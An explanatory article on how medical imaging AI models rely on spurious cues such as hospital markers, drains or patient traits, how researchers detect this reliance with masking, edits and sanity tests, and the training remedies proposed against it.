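The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, called the Stanford paper "damning" and took the chest X-ray result as a sign that something is "deeply wrong". A chest X-ray benchmark is certainly flawed if a model can top it without X-rays, but that doesn't show that a model ignores an X-ray when it has one. Asadi and colleagues write that they "do not claim that models never use images". The same caution applied to the network that Yi and his collaborators trained on X-ray markers alone.

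The cleaned benchmarks provide evidence that models do use the images. They contain only questions that every model got wrong without the image, so a model that ignored images and always gave the same answer to the same question would score zero. Answers vary somewhat between runs, so lucky guesses could raise this to around 20%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 52.3% on the cleaned MedXpertQA-MM, which is hard to explain unless the images helped. The cleaned MicroVQA provides no such evidence, because scores of 15 to 23% are no better than guessing.

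Another approach is to degrade the images gradually. *Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (Hao and Floresca, 2026) did this with MedGemma, a medical model, starting with cases it had answered correctly and confidently. As blur or noise increased, the share of confident correct answers dropped to what the model could have achieved by always giving the same answer, so the images must have influenced its output. Yet at that point it still chose an answer instead of "I don't know" in 16% to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset and the type of damage.

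Hao and Floresca also measured how much more likely the correct answer became when MedGemma received the real question instead of "What is the answer?", with no image in either case. On VQA-RAD, this increase predicted which questions the model would get right with the image (AUC 0.677). The wording and the image may both have contributed to those answers. Questions with revealing wording may also tend to come with easier images.

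Models can ignore the image in individual cases. In an example from *Detect Before You Leap* (2026), InternVL3-38B named the pituitary gland as the source of a mass whether it received the right scan, an unrelated image or a blank one. But giving the same answer with and without the scan doesn't by itself prove that a model ignored the scan. Hao and Floresca point out that a guess from the question's wording can happen to match what the image shows. *Mirage Probes* (2026) likewise treats identical answers only as an indirect sign, because a model's output doesn't show whether it used the image.

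Models also describe scans they never received. In another experiment by Asadi and colleagues, leading models did this for more than 60% of questions on average, without expressing doubt. In *Hearsay*, Vohra (2026) tested three newer models with prompts that falsely stated an image was attached. Most prompts also gave the patient's age, sex and race. GPT-5.4 named diseases for all 36 combinations of patient and scan type, Claude Opus 4.7 did so for six, and Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely did. These results don't show how the newer models would score on the benchmarks without images, but they suggest that scale doesn't inevitably lead models to invent findings.

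In Vohra's experiment, the context was the description of the patient, and the image was missing. Claude Opus 4.7 always declined to diagnose a "skin mole" when the prompt didn't describe the patient, but answered "melanoma" 94% of the time for a 65-year-old white man. When Vohra changed "mole" to "lesion", it declined every time. In 62 of the 94 melanoma answers, the model's explanation acknowledged that there was no image, but the diagnosis field still contained "melanoma". Hospital software that read only that field would have recorded a melanoma.

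## Testing whether a model reads the disease or its surroundings

Withholding the scan shows whether a model can answer without it. It is harder to find out which part of the scan the model's answer depends on. Some tests for this only suggest a cue worth checking, some show that the images contain a cue, and a few show that changing the cue changes the model's answer.

### Heat maps

Heat maps are a popular check because they need only a trained model and an image. Many use the gradient, which measures how much the model's output would change if one pixel became slightly brighter. Software calculates this for every pixel and colours the image accordingly. SHAP, another method, divides the image into patches and hides them in many combinations to estimate how much each patch contributed to the output.

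Heat maps can expose a cue that people can see. *Mask of Truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2025) applied SHAP to a network that detects enlarged hearts in X-rays. In one image, the SHAP heat map highlighted a pacemaker, although the network also responded to the heart.

A map of where a network responded in an image does not show which features it responded to. *COVID-Net* (2020) presents a network for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays. An explanation method highlighted mainly areas in the lungs, which the paper treats as evidence that the network used relevant information. However, Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, point out that the healthy images in its training data came from children, so the network may have learned to estimate age. Because children's lungs are in the same place as adults'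 lungs, the map could look much the same whether the network was detecting disease or estimating age.

Some saliency maps hardly depend on what the model has learned. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which the maps stayed nearly identical after researchers replaced the model's weights with random ones. Such maps may mostly trace edges in the image.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested whether explanation maps reveal a cue that the user doesn't know about in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). As the cue, they added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to training images. In one set of hand X-rays, for example, they added the tag "MGH" to the images of children who hadn't reached puberty. They counted a network as relying on a cue if adding it to other images changed the prediction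 to the class paired with the cue more than 85% of the time. They counted a network as normal if this happened less than 10% of the time.

They then compared maps on a similarity scale where 1 means identical and unrelated images score close to 0. When a network relied on a tag in hand X-rays, maps from four gradient methods scored 0.65 to 0.81 against a map of the tag alone. But the maps also scored 0.46 to 0.61 for a normal network that ignored the tag, so a user who sees the tag highlighted can't be sure that the network uses it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

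A user who doesn't know about the tag may look only at images without it. On those images, the two networks' maps had a similarity score of 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the explanation methods and 0.75 for the fourth. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't alert users to an unknown cue. By their rule of thumb, scores of 0.2 to 0.4 mean weak similarity, so most of the maps did differ. But a developer normally has only one of the two networks and can't make the comparison. The same problem limits the more optimistic view in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) that some explanation methods can detect unknown cues.

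Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. People who hadn't been warned about spurious cues gave a classifier that relied on one a median rating of 4 without explanations and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation. The explanations made them slightly more cautious, but didn't lead them to reject it. Among people who had been warned, only those using a method that tests named concepts rejected the classifier, with a median rating of 2. Most students in the husky experiment identified the snow once they saw the marked regions, but snow is easy to recognise in a photograph.

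### Comparing maps across models

A developer can obtain a second map by training another network. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, present a method called OSCAR that uses three networks:

1. the network under test, trained on data in which a trait such as sex may be linked to the disease
2. a network trained to predict the trait
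3. a baseline network trained to detect the disease on data in which the trait and the disease are not linked.

OSCAR divides each image into regions, ranks them by their average brightness on the heat map, and takes each region's median rank over all the test images. It then measures whether the tested network and the trait network rank the regions similarly. Some similarity is innocent, because any chest X-ray network will probably pay more attention to the chest than to the corners. OSCAR therefore removes the part that the baseline network accounts for. If r is the correlation between two rankings, and T, S and B stand for the tested, trait and baseline networks, the remaining correlation is

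(r_TS − r_TB × r_SB) / √[(1 − r_TB²)(1 − r_SB²)]

With invented values of 0.8 for r_TS, 0.6 for r_TB and 0.5 for r_SB, the result is 0.5/0.69, or 0.72. Much of the similarity between the tested network's ranking and the sex predictor's would remain after accounting for the baseline.

Achara and colleagues tried this on 10,000 CheXpert images chosen so that, with only 50 exceptions, the patients with fluid around the lungs were women and those without it were men. The remaining correlation was between 0.76 and 0.92, depending on the type of network and how the researchers divided the images. It fell toward zero as they added more exceptions, which suggests that the measure tracks the strength of the shortcut.

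A high correlation doesn't prove that the network uses sex, because two networks can respond to the same region for different reasons. The method also requires someone to name the trait, and the images must line up well enough for a region to show the same thing in each. A developer who has enough data to train the baseline could use that network instead, although balancing the data often means discarding images.

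### Hiding the disease

Masking covers the part of the image that shows the disease. If a network still predicts the label, something else in the image must be informative. Researchers can run this test without guessing beforehand what that something is.

Maguolo and Nanni covered the centre of chest X-rays with a black square that hid up to 69% of the image, including most of the lungs. They trained a network to tell which of four public collections each image came from. One was the usual source of COVID-19 images, and the other three contained none. The network separated the COVID-19 collection from each of the others with an AUC of at least 0.92. The result was similar when they evened out the contrast and cropped the images to similar proportions.

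In a second experiment, they trained networks to separate the COVID-19 images from two of the other collections, again with the centre hidden, and used the third for testing. The AUCs were only 0.36 to 0.68. The networks labelled nearly every image as COVID-19, apparently because they had learned to recognise the two familiar collections and put everything else in the COVID-19 class.

These experiments show that a model could have achieved the impressive results reported at the time by using the surroundings. Maguolo and Nanni trained their own networks on the masked images, so their results, like those of the network trained only on X-ray markers, don't show that any published detector relied on the surroundings.

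Sourget and colleagues also took networks trained with the lungs visible and tested them on X-rays with the lungs hidden. They used 93,203 X-rays from PadChest, the Spanish collection, and tested for five conditions. They trained some networks on full images, some on images in which software had hidden the lungs, either along their outline or behind a rectangular box, and some on images in which it had hidden everything except the lungs.

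Networks trained and tested on images with the lungs boxed out had an AUC of at least 0.74 for every condition, with pneumonia the lowest. A simple model given only the patient's birth year and sex and the direction of the X-ray beam reached 0.60 for pneumonia, so these facts alone don't explain the result. Networks trained on full images did better when tested with only the lungs hidden than with only the lungs visible. For three of the conditions, their AUC on the lungs alone was close to 0.5 or below it.

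A radiology resident also looked at images with the lungs masked, and identified the condition in two of the 35 cases where one was present. One of the two was an enlarged heart, which remained visible. His result supports the view that the networks used something other than the usual signs of disease. But he had practised on only ten images, whereas some of the networks had learned from thousands of masked ones.

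#### Objections to masking

A mask can reveal the disease it is supposed to hide. Fluid can flatten the bottom of a lung, and an enlarged heart can push into its inner edge, so a black silhouette of the lungs may suggest either condition. A box hides the outline, but its size and position still depend on the lungs. Sourget and colleagues therefore enlarged the masks step by step. For most conditions, the AUC of the networks trained on full images dropped sharply only when the mask covered most of the picture. For pneumonia, it stayed above chance until nothing was visible. The outline is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Maguolo and Nanni avoided a mask that varies with the lungs by using a square of fixed size, although it left parts of some lungs uncovered.

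Another objection is that a network trained on full X-rays was not trained on X-rays with parts blacked out, so its output may change because the image is unusual, not because the disease is missing. When networks scored poorly on isolated lungs, they may have depended on the surroundings, or the black background may have disrupted their output. The strong results with the lungs hidden are better evidence than these weak results, because an unusual image would rarely help a network separate sick patients from healthy ones.

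Some signs of disease also lie outside the mask. For example, a mask that follows the lungs closely can leave in view some of the fluid that collects around them.

A network can also pass a masking test for the wrong reason. Sourget and colleagues trained networks to detect glaucoma in 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye. Doctors check for glaucoma by comparing the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, with the cup, the hollow at the disc's centre. As would be expected of a sound network, the AUC was 0.58 or lower with the disc hidden and 0.78 with only the disc visible.

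However, the size of the disc alone is not a sign of glaucoma. To test whether size affected the networks, Sourget and colleagues enlarged the visible area in one group of images but not the other. The AUC of the networks trained on isolated discs rose to 1.0 at the smallest enlargement. These networks had evidently learned to respond to the size of the visible area, which a heat map centred on the disc wouldn't reveal. Full photographs contain no cut-out, so networks trained on them may depend less on size.

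### Editing one finding

An edit changes one thing in an image and leaves the rest alone, so any change in the model's answer should come from that edit. Drawing ink around moles and swapping the markers on COVID-19 X-rays changed the surroundings. RoentMod, developed by Cooke and colleagues, instead adds a disease. It takes a real X-ray and a short text prompt, such as one asking for a mass in the right upper lung, and produces a synthetic version of the same patient's X-ray with that finding.

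The researchers started with X-rays without findings, added one of six conditions and ran the original and edited images through four existing models. Each model scores several conditions separately, so an ideal model would raise the score for the added condition and leave scores for unrelated conditions unchanged. In all four, scores for other conditions changed too. In ElixrB, adding unrelated conditions raised scores for pneumonia or fluid inside the lungs (edema) by 58 to 75 percentile points. A 58-point rise would move a score from the 20th percentile to the 78th. Ark+ was less affected overall, but adding a lung mass raised its scores for every other condition by 20 to 58 points.

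Cooke and colleagues conclude that the models treat any sign of illness as a shortcut to every diagnosis. This conclusion depends on the edits adding only what the prompt requested. Two radiologists who didn't know the prompts checked 800 edited images. About 93% looked realistic, and for the six conditions in the main experiment, the requested finding appeared in 89 to 99% of images. The researchers dropped emphysema and lung nodules because they appeared in only 76% and 70% of the images that should have shown them.

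The edits also had side effects. An enlarged heart appeared in 92% of the images with added edema, which is medically reasonable because heart failure often causes both. But it appeared in 35 to 50% of the images for each of the other conditions too, including hernia. The software behind RoentMod learned to generate X-rays from one Boston hospital's images and reports, so the tool used to detect spurious correlations may have picked up some of its own from findings that usually occur together there.

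These side effects probably don't explain all the results. The reported changes are medians, which should shift little if fewer than half the images have an unwanted large heart. But nearly all the edema images also had a large heart, so a higher hernia score after adding edema could be a response to the edema or to the heart.

RoentMod could also leave traces that people can't see. Cooke and colleagues found changes in pixel brightness only in the expected part of the chest, but they acknowledge that subtle changes may remain. They also had mixed results when measuring whether an edited image still resembled the original patient. By one measure, the edited images were closer to the original than a real follow-up X-ray was, but by two others they were generally less close. A useful control is to run an image through the editor without asking for a new finding. If the scores still change,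 the editor is causing at least part of the effect.

Even a perfect edit doesn't show whether the model's response is a mistake. Pneumonia is common in people with lung cancer, so a somewhat higher pneumonia score after adding a mass could be justified. A large rise in every score is harder to justify.

### Misaligned cases and other hospitals

Developers can test a model without artificial images by comparing its accuracy between real patients who fit the spurious correlation and those who don't, as in the drain audit. Achara and colleagues trained a network mostly on female patients with fluid and male patients without it. On a test set in which sex and disease were unrelated, its balanced accuracy was 65.6%, and its accuracy was 25.9% in the worst of the four groups defined by sex and disease.

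Comparing a model's performance on patients with and without the background cue can mislead if the groups differ in other ways. For example, some collapsed lungs may have lacked a drain because the collapse was small, which would also make it harder to detect. Misaligned cases, where the cue doesn't match the disease, are also scarce. If a model detects the disease in 15 of 25 patients who have it but lack the cue, its sensitivity in that group is 60%, with a margin of error of about 19 percentage points either way. With 100 such patients, the margin would still be about 10 points.

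Testing a model on images from another hospital can reveal cues that nobody has identified, as long as those cues are linked to the disease differently there. When Sourget and colleagues tested their networks trained on full PadChest images on X-rays from the American NIH collection, the AUC was 0.72 for fluid around the lungs, 0.62 for pneumonia and only 0.56 for collapsed lungs. Networks trained with the lungs hidden scored between 0.51 and 0.63 across the five conditions, which suggests that most of the cues they had learned from the Spanish X-rays didn't work on the American ones. But the researchers tested these networks on full images after training them on masked ones, which may explain some of their failure.

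As with the COVID-19 detectors, a lower score at a second hospital doesn't show what caused the drop, and a model may still score well there by using a shortcut that works at both hospitals.

External images are expensive to collect, and American regulators discourage developers from using the same test data repeatedly. In *Detecting Spurious Correlations With Sanity Tests for Artificial Intelligence Guided Radiology Systems* (2021), Mahmood, Shrestha and colleagues therefore propose cheaper tests that developers can run first on their own data. They built a pancreatic cancer detector from 82 CT scans of patients with a normal pancreas and 82 of patients with pancreatic tumours. The two groups came from different public collections. They then trained the same kind of network on four versions of the scans.

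| What the network received | AUC on held-out scans |
|---|---|
| Pancreas only | 0.82 |
| Whole scan | 0.95 |
| Whole scan with the pancreas removed | 0.97 |
| Noise only | 0.98 |

To make the noise images, Mahmood and colleagues subtracted each slice of a scan from the next, which removed most of the anatomy. They kept only small, uniform patches of what remained and averaged them. The resulting images contained no recognisable organ, yet a model predicted cancer better from them than from images of the pancreas. The two collections must therefore have differed in how hospitals scanned the patients or processed the images.

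The noise test also addresses an objection to removing the pancreas from the scan. A network might still find real signs of disease in what remains, because a tumour can change the shape of the hole left by the organ and the cancer can affect other parts of the abdomen. Featureless noise contains neither of these signs.

All four networks did significantly worse on 116 patients from outside the two collections, as expected from the tests. Each held-out set contained only 17 scans, though the researchers repeated the split five times. They also used a different type of scan for the outside patients, which could have lowered the scores by itself.

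The tests don't identify which cue a model used. The published description of the cancer collection gave a slice thickness of 2.5 mm, but the files listed values from 0.7 to 7.5 mm, and other scanner settings were missing. Mahmood and colleagues could not determine which of these differences the networks had used.

### Varying how strongly a model encodes a trait

It is hard to mask a patient's age in an image, so *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, by Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, changes the network instead. Its method, ShorT, takes a network that detects disease and adds a second output that predicts age. During training, the corrections from this output can push the part of the network that both outputs share to encode age more strongly, or less strongly if their direction is reversed.

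The researchers trained 125 networks to detect fluid around the lungs, five at each of 25 strengths of this push. They measured how well age could be predicted from each network's internal values and how much its error rates varied with patients' age. If the networks that encode age less are consistently fairer, age is probably contributing to the unfairness.

When the researchers altered the data to widen the age gap between patients with and without fluid, the correlation between age-prediction error and unfairness was −0.668, meaning that networks that were worse at encoding age tended to be fairer. In the original data, the correlation was weak (−0.224) but statistically significant. When the researchers balanced the ages, they found no significant correlation.

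The study also shows that encoding alone reveals little about whether a network relies on a shortcut. Among networks from which age could be predicted to within about nine years, performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of patients' age for those trained on the balanced data and 47% for those trained on the altered data. Achara and colleagues found something similar for sex, which could be predicted with an AUC of 0.92 from the network with the shortcut and 0.91 from the balanced one.

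Brown and colleagues also studied a skin model that was much less sensitive to acne in older patients. People with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the other patients, so a shortcut based on age seemed likely. But the correlation was −0.177 and not statistically significant (p = 0.07), and the researchers conclude that the unfairness doesn't seem to come from a shortcut. They may be right, but −0.177 is close to the −0.224 that they count as a shortcut in the X-ray data, so the acne result doesn't clearly show whether the model uses age.

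Brown and colleagues count a trait's influence on a model as a shortcut if it affects fairness without considerably improving performance, and users of the method must also decide what "considerably" means. In the original data, networks that detected fluid around the lungs became slightly fairer but less accurate when they encoded age less, so users could disagree about whether age was a shortcut. The decision was easier for a model that detected enlarged hearts and seemed to use race as a shortcut, because some versions of it were fairer than the original without being less accurate.

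### An order of tests for a new model

These tests work best in sequence, because the early ones can suggest cues for the later ones to check. Tools such as *SHORTKIT-ML* combine several methods for examining a model's embeddings, but someone still has to decide which cues to label and which images to edit. A reasonable order is:

1. Record where the images and labels came from, and train a simple model on facts such as age, sex, scanner and hospital. How well can the label be predicted without the image?
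2. Train networks on images with the disease region removed, and on noise if possible. Do the surroundings contain a cue, even one that nobody has named? For a model that answers written questions, withhold the image as well.
3. Test the finished model on the masked images. Can this particular model use what is left?
4. Look at heat maps and at groups of errors, preferably with a radiologist. Which cues might be responsible?
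5. Label the suspected cues and compare aligned with misaligned cases. Does the model fail on real patients when the link is broken?
6. Add, remove or swap each cue while keeping the rest of the image fixed, with a control for the editing itself. Does the cue change the answer?
7. For traits that can't be edited, retrain the model with stronger and weaker encoding. Do its errors change with the encoding?
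8. Test the final model at hospitals with different equipment, patients and routines. Does its performance hold up where the links are likely to differ?

Steps 4 to 7 depend on someone thinking of the right cue. Steps 2, 3 and 8 can expose a cue that nobody has thought of, but only if it lies outside the masked region or its link with the disease changes between hospitals. All three can miss a cue that lies within the diseased region and accompanies the label at every hospital. Optic disc size could be such a cue. According to research that Sourget and colleagues cite, clinicians tend to mistake large discs for glaucoma and miss the disease in small ones. Labels from a new hospital could therefore contain the same error, and a model that had learned it would appear correct.

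## Ways to stop a model from relying on the surroundings

A developer who finds an unwanted cue can change the training images, the training procedure, or only the model's last step, which turns its internal values into a score. Some context is worth keeping, as the example of age and hip fractures showed, so these remedies are for cues the developer has decided the model should not use. Most of them require someone to identify the cue first.

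### Balancing, collecting and cropping

The simplest remedy is to make all four combinations of label and cue equally common. The sheep collection has 450 photographs in each aligned group and 50 in each misaligned group. A developer can discard 400 photographs from each aligned group, leaving 200 of the original 1,000, or use each misaligned photograph nine times, for a total of 1,800. Either way, hillsides become equally common with and without sheep, so the background adds no information. When the wool detector finds nothing, the best estimate of the chance of sheep is then 20% on any background, instead of 69% on a hillside.

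Discarding images and repeating them both require a cue label for every image. Discarding wastes data, while repeating lengthens training and adds no new examples, so a network may memorise the repeated images. The number of groups also doubles with each yes-or-no cue, so three cues and a yes-or-no label make 16 groups, some of which may be empty.

Some cues vary by degree. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Patch-wise Tumor Classification on High-Resolution Multimodal Images* (2025) found that the amount of tissue in a small image patch strongly predicted whether the patch was labelled "tumour". The remedy it tested needed two categories, so the researchers had to choose a cut-off between small and large amounts of tissue. Worst-group accuracy improved with both cut-offs they tried, but any cut-off removes the differences in tissue amount between patches on the same side of it.

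Collecting new misaligned cases is better than copying old ones, because each new image shows the disease in a different patient. A hospital's archive may already contain such cases for chest drains, though somebody still has to find the images and check their labels. Many patients with a drain had an X-ray before doctors inserted it, which shows the collapsed lung without the drain, and another after the lung re-expanded, which shows the drain without the collapse.

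Cropping requires no labels for the spurious cue, only the location of the organ. It worked for the ink around moles, but it can't remove a difference in contrast or a drain that crosses the lung, and a tight crop may cut off signs of disease.

### When a second hospital creates a new link

Developers often add images from another hospital to try to make a model more reliable. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *When More is Less*, using four public chest X-ray collections and nine labels. They trained networks on one collection, then on that collection plus a second, and tested both versions on patients from both hospitals. They divided the test data into four groups by hospital and label, and recorded accuracy in the group where the model did worst. Adding the second hospital lowered this accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons, even though it made the training data more like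 the test data.

The likely reason is that prevalence differs between hospitals, as it did in the pneumonia data from NIH and Mount Sinai. In the study's data, 9.25% of CheXpert images are labeled "pneumothorax" (collapsed lung), compared with 0.31% of PadChest images. When the two collections are combined, the odds of that label are about 33 times as high for a CheXpert image as for a PadChest image (calculated from the two percentages).

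A network that uses this link should do better on patients whose hospital predicts the correct diagnosis and worse on the others. This happened in 37 of the 47 comparisons in which worst-group accuracy fell. Some of the drops may have a simpler cause. Adding a second hospital with few diseased patients can lower a network's scores for everyone, so more sick patients fall below the threshold. Compton and colleagues found that harm was more common when the added hospital had a smaller share of diseased patients, which fits both explanations.

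Adding images from a second hospital nearly always helped with enlarged hearts but rarely with pneumonia. Compton and colleagues suggest that enlarged hearts are easier to recognise, so a network relies less on the hospital cue. Part of the benefit also comes from having more images. When the researchers cut the combined training set to the size of the original one, adding the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 51% of comparisons.

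Discarding images to equalise prevalence often helped, but it was less dependable in the cases where adding the second hospital's data had made the model worse. Sometimes training on the balanced set gave a lower worst-group accuracy than training on one hospital's data or on all the data from both. Developers therefore need to compare all three versions on each group of patients.

### Giving more weight to the exceptions

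Instead of changing the images, a developer can change how much each one counts during training. Sagawa and colleagues created Waterbirds to test such a method, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO). If L₁ to L₄ are the average losses in the four groups of sheep photographs, standard training minimises

0.45 L₁ + 0.05 L₂ + 0.05 L₃ + 0.45 L₄

whereas group DRO minimises the largest of the four:

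max(L₁, L₂, L₃, L₄)

The background rule gets 10% of all the photographs wrong but 100% of the misaligned ones. The wool detector gets 20% wrong in every group. Standard training selects the background rule because its average error is lower, while group DRO selects the wool detector because its worst-group error is lower. Where sheep still stand mostly on hillsides, the wool detector is less accurate, at 80% instead of 90%.

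Group DRO needs a cue label for every training image. It also stops working once a network has memorised the training set, because the loss is then close to zero in all four groups. Developers have to prevent memorisation, for instance by stopping training early or penalising large weights.

Just Train Twice (JTT) doesn't require cue labels in the training set. The developer trains one network, lists the training images it gets wrong, and trains a second network that counts those images several times. In the sheep collection, a first network that followed the background would be wrong on exactly the 100 misaligned photographs. But the first network is also likely to get mislabelled images wrong, so JTT gives them extra weight too. Developers usually still need some images with cue labels to decide when to stop training the first network and how much weight to add.

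In *SpurCon*, Nadir, Levi and colleagues (2026) compared several remedies on two datasets. In CheXpert, the label was "pneumothorax" and the cue was any medical device, while in the ISIC skin images the cue was a ruler. Their simplest model was a linear classifier attached to a pretrained medical network. They trained it once in the standard way and once with extra weight for small groups. The table gives accuracy in percent.

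| Method | CheXpert: worst group | average | ISIC: worst group | average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, standard | 35.6 | 63.9 | 0.0 | 98.2 |
| Linear classifier, group weights | 71.0 | 80.0 | 58.6 | 74.8 |
| JTT | 57.3 | 71.1 | 51.0 | 91.4 |

JTT used a network pretrained on everyday photographs, so its lower scores don't show that the method is worse.

The CheXpert result is good evidence that group weights reduced the classifier's reliance on devices. Its AUC rose from 0.690 to 0.888 on a test set with equal numbers of patients with and without devices in each class.

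The ISIC result is harder to interpret. About 98.2% of the test images were benign, so a model that called every lesion benign would get exactly the scores in the first row, whether or not it used rulers. Adding weights raised the worst-group accuracy but lowered the AUC from 0.863 to 0.835. Much of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from the model calling more lesions malignant, which a lower threshold could also have achieved.

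### Supervising where the model looks

Labels don't show where the disease is, but a developer can supply information about location separately. In *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification*, Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained networks with outlines of the lungs as well as labels. During training, software drew a heat map of the regions that contributed to each answer. A second network learned to distinguish these maps from real lung outlines, and the classifier was penalized when the second network could tell its map from an outline. The outlines and the second network aren't needed after training, so the finished model runs as fast as one trained without them.

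The researchers used a public collection of 21,165 X-rays with four labels, including COVID-19 and viral pneumonia. Their method improved F1 (p = 0.012), a measure that combines sensitivity with the share of alarms that are correct. However, they added rotated and blurred copies of scarce images before splitting the collection into training and test sets, so copies of the same X-ray may have been in both. They also didn't test the networks on another collection.

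The heat maps became more concentrated in the lungs, but the training had rewarded this, so it isn't independent evidence that the networks used the disease. Batchuluun and colleagues caution that a map inside the lungs doesn't guarantee a correct answer. A network can also avoid the penalty while relying on something else within the lung area, such as a drain or the contrast of one hospital's scanner.

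Outlines of the disease would be more specific than outlines of the lungs. In the study by Graf and colleagues, the model trained on images with the lung collapse marked did about equally well on images with and without chest tubes. But an expert has to outline the disease in each image, whereas software can outline the lungs.

Developers can also supply this guidance during pretraining. In *Beyond Classification*, Bai, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that a vision transformer could classify breast ultrasound images reliably even though the patches most related to its answer lay outside the lesion. They report that attention moved toward the lesion when they pretrained the model with lesion outlines, matched pairs of altered images, or text, and that text worked best. They attribute text's success to the diagnostic knowledge in medical language. This explanation seems incomplete, because each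 text was a standard phrase derived from the image's label and didn't give the lesion's location.

### Separating disease features from cue features

Other methods try to keep information about the cue out of the features that a network uses for diagnosis. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compares two versions of this idea with simple rebalancing.

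In the adversarial version, a second classifier tries to predict the cue from the network's internal values. Training reverses its corrections before they reach the shared part of the network, which pushes that part to make the cue unpredictable. The other version divides the internal values into two sets, z₁ for the disease and z₂ for the cue. It minimises

classification loss + λ × D(z₁, z₂)

where the classification loss covers both predictions, D measures how strongly the two sets depend on each other, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers tried three measures for D: distance correlation, mutual information and maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). All the methods need a cue label for each training image.

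In one experiment, researchers trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs in CheXpert images, selecting the training images so that the patient's sex matched the label 95% of the time. They then tested the networks on one group of patients in which sex and disease were unrelated and another in which the link was reversed. The last column shows how often another classifier could recover the patient's sex from the disease features, where random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

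| Method | AUC, no link | AUC, link reversed | Sex recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% |
| Adversarial | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% |
| Adversarial, rebalanced | 0.85 | 0.72 | 61% |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% |
| Distance correlation, rebalanced | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% |
| Mutual information, rebalanced | 0.86 | 0.84 | 50% |
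| MMD | 0.74 | 0.49 | 82% |
| MMD, rebalanced | 0.82 | 0.77 | 60% |

Rebalancing alone scored 0.01 below the best separation methods, which is less than the variation between training runs. Separation had a clearer advantage on retinal scans, where the cue was an artificial noise filter. With the link reversed, the AUC was 0.90 for rebalancing alone and 0.98 for distance correlation with rebalancing.

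Distance correlation probably needed rebalancing because the penalty conflicts with the labels when disease and cue are linked. In the sheep collection, a feature that perfectly detected wool would still be correlated with one that perfectly detected hillsides, so a penalty on dependence would discourage a network from having both. Rebalancing would remove this conflict. Evidently the conflict doesn't always make rebalancing necessary, since mutual information worked without it.

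MMD may have failed for a more basic reason. As Müller and Berens define it, the penalty is zero when z₁ and z₂ have the same distribution. Two identical copies of a feature have the same distribution but depend on each other completely, so the penalty doesn't necessarily discourage the overlap it is meant to remove.

The remedies also help less when the link between the cue and the label is weak. In an experiment with handwritten digits, they gave little benefit until the cue matched the label in more than about 85% of the training images. At 98%, the best methods raised the AUC by 25 to 30 points on images with the link reversed.

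Real datasets can contain several misleading cues at once. *MIMM-X* (Fay, Reguigui and colleagues, 2025) extends the mutual-information method to handle more than one. In its CheXpert experiment, both sex and age predicted fluid around the lungs in the training data. When both links were reversed for testing, standard training gave the right answer for 42.6% of patients, compared with 51.0% for an earlier method that removes only one cue and 70.4% for MIMM-X. Removing one cue evidently left the networks able to use the other.

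Rebalancing reached 70.3% in the same test. On brain scans, MIMM-X did slightly better than rebalancing when the links were reversed (82.8% compared with 81.9%), but rebalancing did better when there was no link (87.3% compared with 82.6%). Fay and colleagues point out that rebalancing enlarged the brain-scan training set by 224.3%, which slowed training. Both methods require the developer to name the cues in advance.

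Nadir and colleagues' method, SpurCon, needs fewer cue labels. For one cue, an expert labels 40 images, ten from each group. Software separately averages the embeddings of the images with the cue and those without it, then labels every other image by whichever average is closer. These labels were accurate for devices in CheXpert (AUC 0.973) but less accurate for rulers in the ISIC images (0.809).

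Training then pulls together the embeddings of images with the same diagnosis. It pulls hardest on two images of the same patient that differ in the cue, such as X-rays with and without a device. Training updates only a small added network, so it took about 8 minutes on the skin images, compared with 46 for JTT. Worst-group accuracy was 73.0% on CheXpert and 65.0% on ISIC. The group-weighted linear classifier reached 71.0% and 58.6%, so most of the gain over standard training came from the group weighting. With 20% of the expert's labels made wrong, worst-group accuracy on ISIC fell to 58.9%, which removed nearly all of SpurCon's advantage over that classifier.

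### Changing only the last step

Retraining a whole network takes a lot of computation, and sometimes a developer can't change a pretrained model at all. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) keeps the network's features and retrains only the final layer, using a small set of images with equal numbers from each group. It requires cue labels for this set but not for the original training images. Kina and Petersen tried it on the CheXpert network that had learned to rely on drains. The AUC on misaligned cases rose from 0.23 to 0.45, still slightly below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

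Kina and Petersen base their own remedy on calibration. In a calibrated model, 69% of the patients who receive a score of 0.69 have the disease. They argue that standard training tends to calibrate a model separately for patients with and without a drain, so its average scores follow each group's prevalence in the training data and become misleading when the link between drains and disease disappears.

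The remedy converts each group's scores to the same reference prevalence. If r is the original score, π the group's prevalence in training and π* the reference prevalence, the new score is

(π*/π) r / [(π*/π) r + ((1 − π*)/(1 − π)) (1 − r)]

In the sheep collection, a hillside without detected wool scores 0.69, and the prevalence of sheep on hillsides is 0.9. With a reference prevalence of 0.5, the new score is

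(0.5/0.9 × 0.69) / (0.5/0.9 × 0.69 + 0.5/0.1 × 0.31) = 0.38/1.93 = 0.20

The conversion gives the same 20% that a model would learn from balanced data, but requires no retraining. It also raises the probability from 0.31 to 0.80 for a picture taken elsewhere with detected wool. The converted answer depends only on the wool detector.

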